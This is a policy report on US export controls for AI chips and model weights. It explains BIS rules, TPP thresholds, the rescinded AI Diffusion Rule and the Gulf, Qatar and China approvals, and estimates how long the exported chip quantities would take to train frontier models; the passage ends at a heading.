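# US exports of AI compute clusters and model weights, and what they do to American influence over AI development

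## AI chips, model weights and the US power to control their export

The United States controls the export of the specialized chips that companies use to build and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for commercial goods that also have military uses. The current AI chip controls began in October 2022 and initially targeted China. BIS has since extended them to more countries, to chips made abroad and, in November 2026, to chips that customers use over a network without taking delivery. In 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted foreign access to two AI models.

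When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the United States was committed both to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands. (The announcement refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, the term US agencies now use.) These aims conflict when a foreign buyer asks for tens of thousands of chips at once. Supporters of such a sale expect the buyer to become dependent on American suppliers, which would give the United States leverage over it. Critics expect the United States to lose much of its leverage once the chips have left the country. Judging who is right requires knowing what the chips and models do, where US authority over them comes from, and what influence over AI consists of.

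### Clusters, training and weights

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, the developer feeds it huge amounts of text, images or practice problems, measures its errors, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The chips must exchange results constantly because each adjustment depends on results from all of them. Developers therefore use a compute cluster, which consists of thousands of AI chips networked in one or more data centers to work on a single task.

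Running a finished model, called inference, leaves its weights unchanged. The chips apply the model's arithmetic to a request and return an answer. A single request needs far fewer chips than a training run, but a popular service handles so many requests at once that its total demand can match or exceed that of training. According to *AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the same hardware does both jobs. A data center that a buyer says is for serving customers may therefore also be able to train models, if it has enough chips and a fast enough network between them.

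Analysts measure the size of AI compute clusters in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the roughly 60 largest AI data centers, including those under construction in July 2026, total about 12 million H100-equivalents, an average of about 200,000 each.

Unlike chips, model weights are a computer file, and a copy costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per weight, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But running the model requires chips with enough fast memory to hold the whole file. At that precision, storing the weights alone takes about 20 of Nvidia's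 H200 chips. Anyone who has both the file and the chips can run and alter the model without asking the developer.

### Where American leverage comes from

Governments that want to control AI tend to focus on chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual three reasons. Computing power is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is also excludable, because a government can deny someone a chip, and quantifiable, because one can count operations per second. Data, algorithms and finished models lack this combination of properties.

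American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One foreign company, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to the same report. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the three most important inputs: the silicon wafers that TSMC makes with its most advanced processes, the packaging that joins several pieces of silicon into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korea.

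*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between positions a country holds in the supply chain through companies headquartered there and those it holds through production on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the report's inventory, while Swiss territory holds one. Vietnamese companies hold one, and Vietnamese territory holds four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection amounts to government control. A government needs some legal instrument to gain that control, so a head office in California does not by itself give the US government power over a factory in Taiwan.

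The US applies its export controls to foreign-made AI chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the EAR apply to a foreign-made item if its maker relied on certain US technology or software, or on equipment that itself derives from US technology. Chipmakers abroad use American design software and manufacturing tools, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip. A chip that Nvidia designs in California, TSMC fabricates in Taiwan and a server maker ships from there to Brazil is subject to US export law even though it never enters the US. The rule has applied to these chips worldwide since January 2025, according to the law firm Covington. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept that reach when it rewrote its controls in November 2026. BIS can require permission for any shipment subject to the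 EAR, but not every such shipment needs it.

Scarcity adds to this leverage. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and that demand still exceeds supply, even though the capacity manufacturers sell each quarter doubles about every nine months. In May, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that chip production had become the factor limiting the whole buildout, since new factories take years to build. It argued that this gives the United States more leverage and more reason to care where each chip goes.

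This leverage lasts only as long as buyers cannot get chips elsewhere. The main alternative is Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could drop to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. A government that wants a very large cluster in late 2026 therefore has almost no suppliers outside the United States and its partners. Ansari is less sure that this will last, and describes the period of such concentrated chip manufacture as a narrowing window.

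### Who has the computing power

The newest figures come from Epoch AI's database of chip imports, last updated on November 12, 2026. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 percent for every other country. The US share is growing and reached 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news account *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

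Epoch AI bases these estimates on customs records. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade data show where the chips go next. These data are least reliable when someone has a reason to misdeclare a shipment. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a range wide enough to make China's share, about a tenth of the total, uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI count, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the total and China 15 percent. That count measured the performance of known clusters rather than chip deliveries, so the lower recent figure for China is not evidence that its share fell.

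Location is also only one way to divide the total. Woodward and Rogoyski put the share that the United States and China together control at about 90 percent, well above the 82 percent located on their territory according to the import data. American companies own a good deal of the computing power in other countries. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models rent the chips they train on. A cluster in the Gulf or Southeast Asia can therefore have a host state, an owner, an operator who decides who uses it, and customers, all of different nationalities.

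### How an export decision works

Suppose that a server maker in Taiwan wants to ship several thousand Nvidia chips to a data center in Malaysia. Its lawyers start by classifying the goods. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code. The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090, and the one for computers that contain them is 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance, or TPP:

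TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of "multiply-accumulate" operations, which make up most AI computation. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The October 2023 rules placed data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a.

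TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic speed, but running a large model often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A threshold based on TPP alone would miss much of that improvement, and BIS has begun to consider memory bandwidth too. In January, BIS (2026) opened the way for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, but only if their total memory bandwidth is also below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

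The next factor is the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, from A:5, the most favored, to D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Since November 19, 2026, exporters of advanced AI chips have needed a license for destinations in D:5 and two other groups of concern, D:1 and D:4. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, in which chips are passed on to users or countries the US government has not approved. The server maker in the example therefore needs a license. If it were shipping to Germany, it would not need one on the basis of destination alone.

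Exporting chips to a company requires a license if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips are going elsewhere (Holland & Knight, 2026). A sale to a Beijing company's German subsidiary therefore needs a license, even though the same sale to a German-owned company does not. Under the November rule, an exporter also needs a license, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places. That is the TPP of about 760 H200s, a small fraction of a modern cluster.

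If a license requirement applies, the exporter checks for an exemption. In the five newly added countries, BIS exempts shipments to qualifying companies with US headquarters if the exporter reports them. Elsewhere it has used approved lists. When it moved the United Arab Emirates into group A:5 in July 2026, for example, it still required licenses for chips unless every recipient and end user there was on such a list. Without an exemption, the exporter applies to BIS, which has a stated review policy for each kind of case. A "presumption of denial" means BIS will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. An approval can carry conditions, such as who may use the chips, how the operator secures them and what it must report.

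US jurisdiction continues after delivery. A later shipment to a third country (a reexport), a transfer to someone else in the same country or a change of use can each require a separate license. If the Malaysian operator begins by serving local banks and two years later rents the chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, the November rule applies to that change, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. The Commerce Department alone investigates violations and enforces the controls, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes, but violations are hard to find. In Ansari's assessment, the controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion and block equivalent access through the cloud, but they provide no means of doing any of these.

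Model weights currently have no code of their own on the list. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes how BIS extended its controls to weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two models by issuing a directive to their developer. In November 2026, BIS deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the code for weights.

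### Five powers

People who argue about whether exports raise or lower American influence often have different things in mind. Influence over how AI evolves is best understood as five separate powers:

- deciding who can train advanced models
- setting the terms on which others use chips and models
- seeing what they do with them
- cutting off their access
- setting limits on development, for example by requiring safety tests or by capping or slowing training runs

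A single export can strengthen one form of American influence and weaken another. The power to decide who can train frontier models depends on chips being scarce, and Washington uses it mostly by refusing exports. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that nearly all countries could aspire to run models on their own soil but could not train them at the leaders' pace, so this power applies to only a small group. For most buyers, a modest shipment therefore changes little about who trains frontier models, though a very large one might change that.

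Terms of use come from license conditions and from contracts, in which a cloud company or model developer can forbid otherwise legal uses. Both have little effect if nobody can check compliance, and whether anyone can check depends on who operates the machines. Cloud providers already record which customer used how many chips, for how long and with how much power, and Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as deployable today. However, the records don't cover companies or governments that run their own clusters. Chips that meter their own use could fill this gap, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

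The effect of cutting off access depends on what the foreign user has. A developer can withdraw a model it serves over a network within days, and an operator can lock a customer out of rented chips. But a cluster that a foreign buyer owns and keeps in its own country will go on working whatever Washington decides, and the United States can only withhold repairs, replacements and the next generation of chips. Because new capacity is doubling every nine months, that is a serious penalty, but it takes effect slowly. Once someone has copied a model's weights, there is no later shipment of them for the United States to withhold.

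Limits on development depend on the other four powers. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report large training runs. Ansari observes that both relied on developers to state their own figures. A government can impose such rules on companies within its borders. To enforce them elsewhere, it has to know where the large clusters are and what runs on them, and it needs something to withhold from an operator who ignores the limit.

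## What the United States has approved since 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a single set of rules for AI chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration shelved it four months later and has since approved large exports one company or one country at a time. These approvals differ in size and in how much they leave for the US government to decide later.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its slow repeal

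BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025. The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement depending on where the buyer was located and where its parent company was headquartered. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy almost freely. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries of group D:5, including China, for which BIS would continue to presume that license applications should be denied. Every other country fell into tier 2, which put Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union in the same category as the Gulf states.

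BIS set the tier 2 limits in TPP. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) translated them into numbers of "advanced GPUs", which work out to chips with the TPP of an H200:

- A company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 chips) without a license, and these small orders did not count toward any national limit.
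- Larger orders in a given country could add up to 790 million TPP (about 50,000 chips) from 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval below that limit and denial above it.
- A government that aligned its export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States could double its country's limit to about 100,000 chips.
- A company that met a list of security standards could become a "national validated end user" and buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years.

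Companies from tier 1 countries could apply for a broader status that let them build data centers around the world without a license for each shipment. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any single tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the EAR for dictating where a company keeps its computing power.

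The 50,000-chip limit, which drew the most attention, applied only to chips going to buyers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not validated. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips going to validated end users did not count toward the host country's allocation. A Gulf state could therefore have hosted several hundred thousand chips, provided that most of them went to companies BIS had vetted. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the cap as an admission that BIS could not police every buyer. Limiting the total in circulation would at least leave fewer surplus chips to leak to China.

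On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not send a final replacement rule to the White House office that reviews regulations until February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). When the press reported that year that a similar system was coming back, the department called the old one "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

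Meanwhile, the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department should have submitted its announcement that it would not enforce the rule to Congress. GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that it should have, because a blanket decision not to enforce a rule is itself a rule. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mainly about the use of chips over a network.

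During those 18 months, BIS enforced the chip license requirement only for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (except some also in a favored group) and for companies from D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they operated. Malaysia and Brazil, which would have had caps under the AI Diffusion Rule, had neither a cap nor a destination-based license requirement until November 2026. The Gulf states had to negotiate because they were in D:4, a group that BIS created because of missile proliferation. Shelving the rule meant that much of the world needed no approval, so a list of Washington's approvals does not cover all US chip exports.

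### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf the same week the department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 15, he and the president of the United Arab Emirates attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would start with a 1-gigawatt data center and eventually draw 5 gigawatts, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, a state-backed Emirati technology group, would lead a consortium with American partners to build it. The two governments also announced a cooperation framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

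The best-known figure from that week, 500,000 chips a year, did not come from either government. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* notes that the White House and State Department statements did not specify which chips the campus would use. It attributes the figure to earlier reports by Reuters and others about a pending deal that would let the UAE import up to that many Nvidia chips annually. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the figure as a guaranteed import quota, of which G42 would keep 20 percent, or 100,000 chips a year.

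The Saudi announcements were commercial. According to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Others Strike Deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain*, Nvidia planned to ship 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, a Saudi AI company with government backing. Nvidia could sign such a contract without BIS approval, but it needed a license to deliver the chips. Neither government published anything that week that replaced the license requirement for Saudi Arabia or the UAE, so the May agreements showed an intention to approve exports but did not authorize any.

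### The licenses for G42 and Humain

Six months later, on November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports to both companies of "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The wording could mean 35,000 between them or 35,000 each, but Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the limit applied to each company. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) also gives 35,000 for each country. The combined limit is therefore 70,000, though "the equivalent of" suggests that the companies could take a different number of other chips with the same computing power.

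The 35,000 chips for G42 are about a third of the annual share that SemiAnalysis had reported in May. In January 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the sale modest because a gigawatt of data center capacity takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that ratio, each company received enough for 7 percent of a gigawatt.

The approvals look large, however, compared with the limits in the old AI Diffusion Rule. Even at the TPP of Nvidia's B200, an earlier Blackwell chip than the GB300, 35,000 chips amount to 1.26 billion TPP, about 60 percent more than the rule's standard allocation for a country over three years. Under that rule, G42 could have bought that much only as a validated end user, or if its government's cap had been doubled and G42 had received most of it.

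The conditions are harder to compare because the department has not published most of them. It made the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", said that BIS was discussing these with the companies, and promised to monitor compliance. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, set out its requirements for validated end users in more than two pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. They covered ownership, staff, suppliers and physical security, and included the US government's strictest standard for civilian cloud services. Soliman, who supports the Gulf sales, urged the department to publish the new terms and set a timetable for delivery. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether G42 had to accept stricter or looser controls than the shelved rule would have imposed.

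G42 (2025) described the approval as a move from planning to deployment and linked it to Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster it was building for OpenAI on the Abu Dhabi campus. The full cluster would require about 14 times as many chips as the approval allowed.

### Case-by-case review for China

The United States still requires a license to export advanced chips to China, but it has changed how it reviews applications for some of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out are eligible, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

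Under the rule, the total computing power of a given chip that a seller exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since that chip came on the market. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The limit rises with each domestic sale and stops rising once American customers move on to newer chips.

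An applicant must also certify that:

- the exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users
- no military or intelligence user, and no company on a US blacklist, will receive the chips or remote access to them
- the buyer screens its own customers and has adequate physical security
- a cloud provider that buys the chips will not pass model weights trained on them to users the license does not name, unless BIS agrees

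The applicant must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must then test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states.

BIS can check some of these conditions more easily than others. The laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and Nvidia's sales records show how many H200s it has shipped within the United States. The promises about military users and trained weights concern what happens inside Chinese data centers after delivery, and the exporter vouches for them based on what its customer has told it. BIS reserves the right to verify any certification by any method it finds appropriate, but it does not explain how it would do this in China.

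The change also applies only to exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States for testing before it goes to China. Entering the country makes the chip an import, which could help the government justify charging fees on these sales. In discussing the legal authority for such fees, the Congressional Research Service (2026) pointed to a 1976 Supreme Court decision that the president's power to adjust imports for national security reasons includes charging license fees.

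The rule authorizes no particular sale, so it cannot be used to determine how many chips China has bought under the policy. BIS expected about 100 additional license applications a year, but some may not be approved, and approved chips may not be delivered. The lack of a sales figure does not mean that nothing has been sold.

### Named recipients in the UAE

In July 2026, the UAE moved from individual approvals to standing ones when BIS removed it from country groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5 in the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The A:5 designation covers the whole country for most members, but AI chips can go to the UAE without a license only if the receiving company and every end user are on an approved list. The rule sets no maximum number of chips for those recipients.

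The list has three parts. The first covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. The second covers G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise, and to keep it they must become US companies or apply again. The third covers eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries.

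The government agencies and American companies can also use an exemption known as Strategic Trade Authorization to receive other sensitive goods without a license, subject to conditions. G42 and Core42 are approved only for chips. BIS intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati company that is not on the list.

Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS described the assessment as case by case, so a company's first approval still resembles a licensing decision, but the company does not have to ask again each time it wants more chips. BIS expects the whole rule to lead to about 50 fewer license applications a year.

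Even license-free exports to approved recipients are subject to the EAR's separate restrictions on dangerous uses, such as weapons programs, and on sales to blacklisted parties. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, advise exporters to check every end user as well as the purchaser. This matters for a cloud business because an approved company cannot use its place on the list to pass chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a license.

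In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) linked the change to the UAE's growing role in US strategy toward Iran. BIS also cited military cooperation, as well as Emirati investment and the UAE's own export controls. An approval based partly on an alliance can survive doubts about a particular shipment, but it is vulnerable if relations worsen.

### Qatar's quota and Nvidia's plan for Israel

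On November 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce said it had agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that US companies operate. Dow Jones describes these data centers as "owned by" American companies, but the department wrote "operated", and a company can operate a data center that someone else owns.

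The department put the value at tens of billions of dollars. It said the deal includes requirements on physical security, remote access and customer screening, and that BIS will monitor compliance continuously. It did not publish the text of those requirements or specify which chips Qatar may buy. Three hundred thousand H200s would have a total TPP of about 4.7 billion, compared with about 10.8 billion for the same number of B200s. Chips due in 2027 and 2028 will be faster still. If Qatar's quota counts chips, the computing power it allows will grow with each new generation, unlike the limit on G42 and Humain, which was expressed in equivalents of a named chip.

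The quota would be six times the AI Diffusion Rule's standard country allocation if filled with H200s, and nearly 14 times if filled with B200s. But two-thirds of the chips are for American-operated data centers, which the rule would have treated separately. A better comparison is between QAI's share, at most 100,000 chips, and the rule's allowance for a national validated end user. If all 100,000 were B200s, they would have the computing power of about 228,000 H200s, less than the 320,000 that the Biden administration would have allowed a qualifying company over two years. The Qatar deal is therefore not clearly more generous than the AI Diffusion Rule.

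A week later, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its Blackwell and Rubin chips in Israel by 2030. Dow Jones reported both announcements under a headline about "up to 500,000" chips. The Qatar figure is a maximum that the US government has agreed to authorize. The Israeli figure is Nvidia's account of what its customers intend to install, so it does not count as a US approval.

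### What Washington still decides

The United States has approved exports mainly through licenses for particular buyers, quotas agreed with other governments, and standing exemptions for named recipients. The decisions the US government still has to make later depend on which of these it used.

With a license, BIS decides who receives the chips, how many, and on what terms. When G42 or Humain wanted more than 35,000 chips, it had to apply again, and BIS could first examine how the company had handled the earlier ones. The China policy works the same way, with standard conditions added. Delay favors Washington because chips do not move until an official approves them, but it hurts buyers, who may have a data center ready and no permission to fill it. Soliman warned that such delays reduce the return on chips that newer models soon surpass.

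A quota sets the total, the period and the main recipients in advance. In the Qatar announcement, the department "has agreed to authorize" the exports, which leaves room for separate licenses within the quota. BIS could then still check security before each delivery and hold back later ones if an operator broke the terms. But because the United States has promised the chips to a government, withholding them is likely to become a diplomatic dispute rather than an administrative matter, as refusing a license to a single company would be. Qatar will have received only part of its chips in the early years, however, so it has a reason to comply in order to get the rest.

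For the named recipients in the UAE, Washington has already made the main decision and given up control over quantity. It can still add companies, restrict dangerous uses and pursue violations. It can also remove a company quickly, because export control law lets BIS change its regulations without advance notice or public comment. But the default has reversed, so Microsoft or Oracle can continue to import chips into the UAE unless officials decide to stop them. For G42 and Core42, the usual default returns in April 2027, when their exemption expires unless BIS extends it.

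The AI Diffusion Rule would have combined all three, with licenses for ordinary buyers, quotas for countries and standing approval for vetted companies. It differs from the current system mainly in how much Washington would have fixed publicly and in advance. Buyers in Kenya and Qatar would have faced the same limits, and BIS had set up a public dashboard to show how much of each country's allocation it had licensed. Negotiating each deal separately gives the United States more freedom to ask for something in return and to treat close partners better than doubtful ones. It also makes the total approved harder for Congress or anyone else to track.

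### Authorized, delivered and running

The approvals with fixed numbers allow up to 370,000 chips in total, 70,000 for G42 and Humain and 300,000 for Qatar. Of these, 170,000 are for the Gulf states' own companies and 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate. These figures are maximums and don't measure the computing power already in the Gulf. Before the chips can be used, the buyer has to pay for them, Nvidia or another supplier has to allocate them from scarce production, and the data center needs power and cooling.

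The best evidence of construction comes from the Abu Dhabi campus. Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* reported in May 2026 that the first 200 megawatts were nearly ready. The UAE Embassy expects the first 500 megawatts to come online in 2026, according to its *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which dates from after the July rule. Neither source gives the number of chips installed. By Soliman's ratio, 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips, nearly three times what G42 received permission to buy in November 2025. Filling that capacity would therefore require chips beyond that approval, either licensed to other companies or exported under the July exemption.

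In the table, "no figure" marks a gap in the evidence and does not mean zero.

| Recipient | Authorized | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, UAE (November 2025) | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | No figure | No figure |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia (November 2025) | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | No figure | No figure |
| Buyers in China and Macau (January 2026) | No fixed number; license needed; for each chip, at most half the computing power shipped to US customers | No figure | No figure |
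| Named recipients in the UAE (July 2026) | No maximum; G42 and Core42 approved until April 6, 2027 | No figure | No chip count; 500 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus expected online in 2026 |
| QAI, Qatar (November 2026) | Up to 100,000 chips through 2028, agreed in principle | No figure | No figure |
| US-operated data centers in Qatar (November 2026) | Up to 200,000 chips through 2028, agreed in principle | No figure | No figure |

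## How many exported chips it takes to train a frontier model

G42 may buy 35,000 chips and Qatar's QAI may receive up to 100,000. To compare those quantities with what OpenAI or Anthropic uses, one has to convert them into training time:

training time = total operations ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved)

A GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations (single multiplications or additions) a second. A well-run training job might achieve only 40 percent of that peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At that rate, 35,000 GB300s perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. They would take 33 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. A cluster of 100,000 GB300s would take 12 days. A data center at the November rule's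 threshold of 12 million TPP, about 760 H200s, would take more than ten years.

### Chip speed and utilization

Nvidia advertises twice the speed used here. It lists 360 × 10^15 operations a second for a rack of 72 GB300s working on 16-bit numbers, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.5 × 10^15 per chip and labels it "dense". The advertised rate applies only when half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern, which the chip can skip. Training rarely meets that condition, so the dense rate is the right one to use.

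A developer can double the dense rate by training with 8-bit numbers, which would cut the two training times to about 17 and 6 days. The lower precision makes it harder to keep training stable, and not every developer uses it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) examined models from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found one, MiniMax-M2, whose developer said it was trained in 8-bit.

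The 40 percent figure is optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training, partly because the Chinese companies used H800s, which have slower connections than the chips sold elsewhere. A new operator running its first very large cluster could easily fall in that range too. At 20 percent instead of 40, every training run would take twice as long.

### What the largest models take

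OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest current estimate of training compute. Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch AI's figures, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. The table shows how long clusters of GB300s would take to complete a training run of that size and one of 10^26 operations.

| Chips | 10^26 operations, 40% of peak | 10^26, 20% of peak | GPT-6 Astra's estimate, 40% | GPT-6 Astra's estimate, 20% |
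|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 33 days | 66 days | 311 days | 622 days |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 23 days | 109 days | 218 days |
| 300,000 | 4 days | 8 days | 36 days | 73 days |

If all the chips were in one well-connected cluster and used only for training, 100,000 of them could match the largest known training run in about four months. With 35,000, it would take most of a year at best, and competitors would have trained more advanced models by then.

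These estimates have wide margins of error. Developers rarely publish their totals, so Epoch AI estimates them from a model's size and training data, the hardware, or the model's performance. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the true figure may differ from the estimate by a factor of 3 when the evidence is good, 10 when it is weaker, and 31 when the estimate is a best guess. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

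Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that a frontier model can take far less computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that this total includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov's working guess for Claude Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26 operations, which would take 99 days on 35,000 GB300s or 35 days on 100,000.

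More training compute does not guarantee a better model. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Yet the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

So the 35,000 chips approved for G42 could complete the final training run of most of the Claude models released this year in about a month per model. The export looks large by this measure, but Anthropic uses many more chips than that.

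### Power and cost

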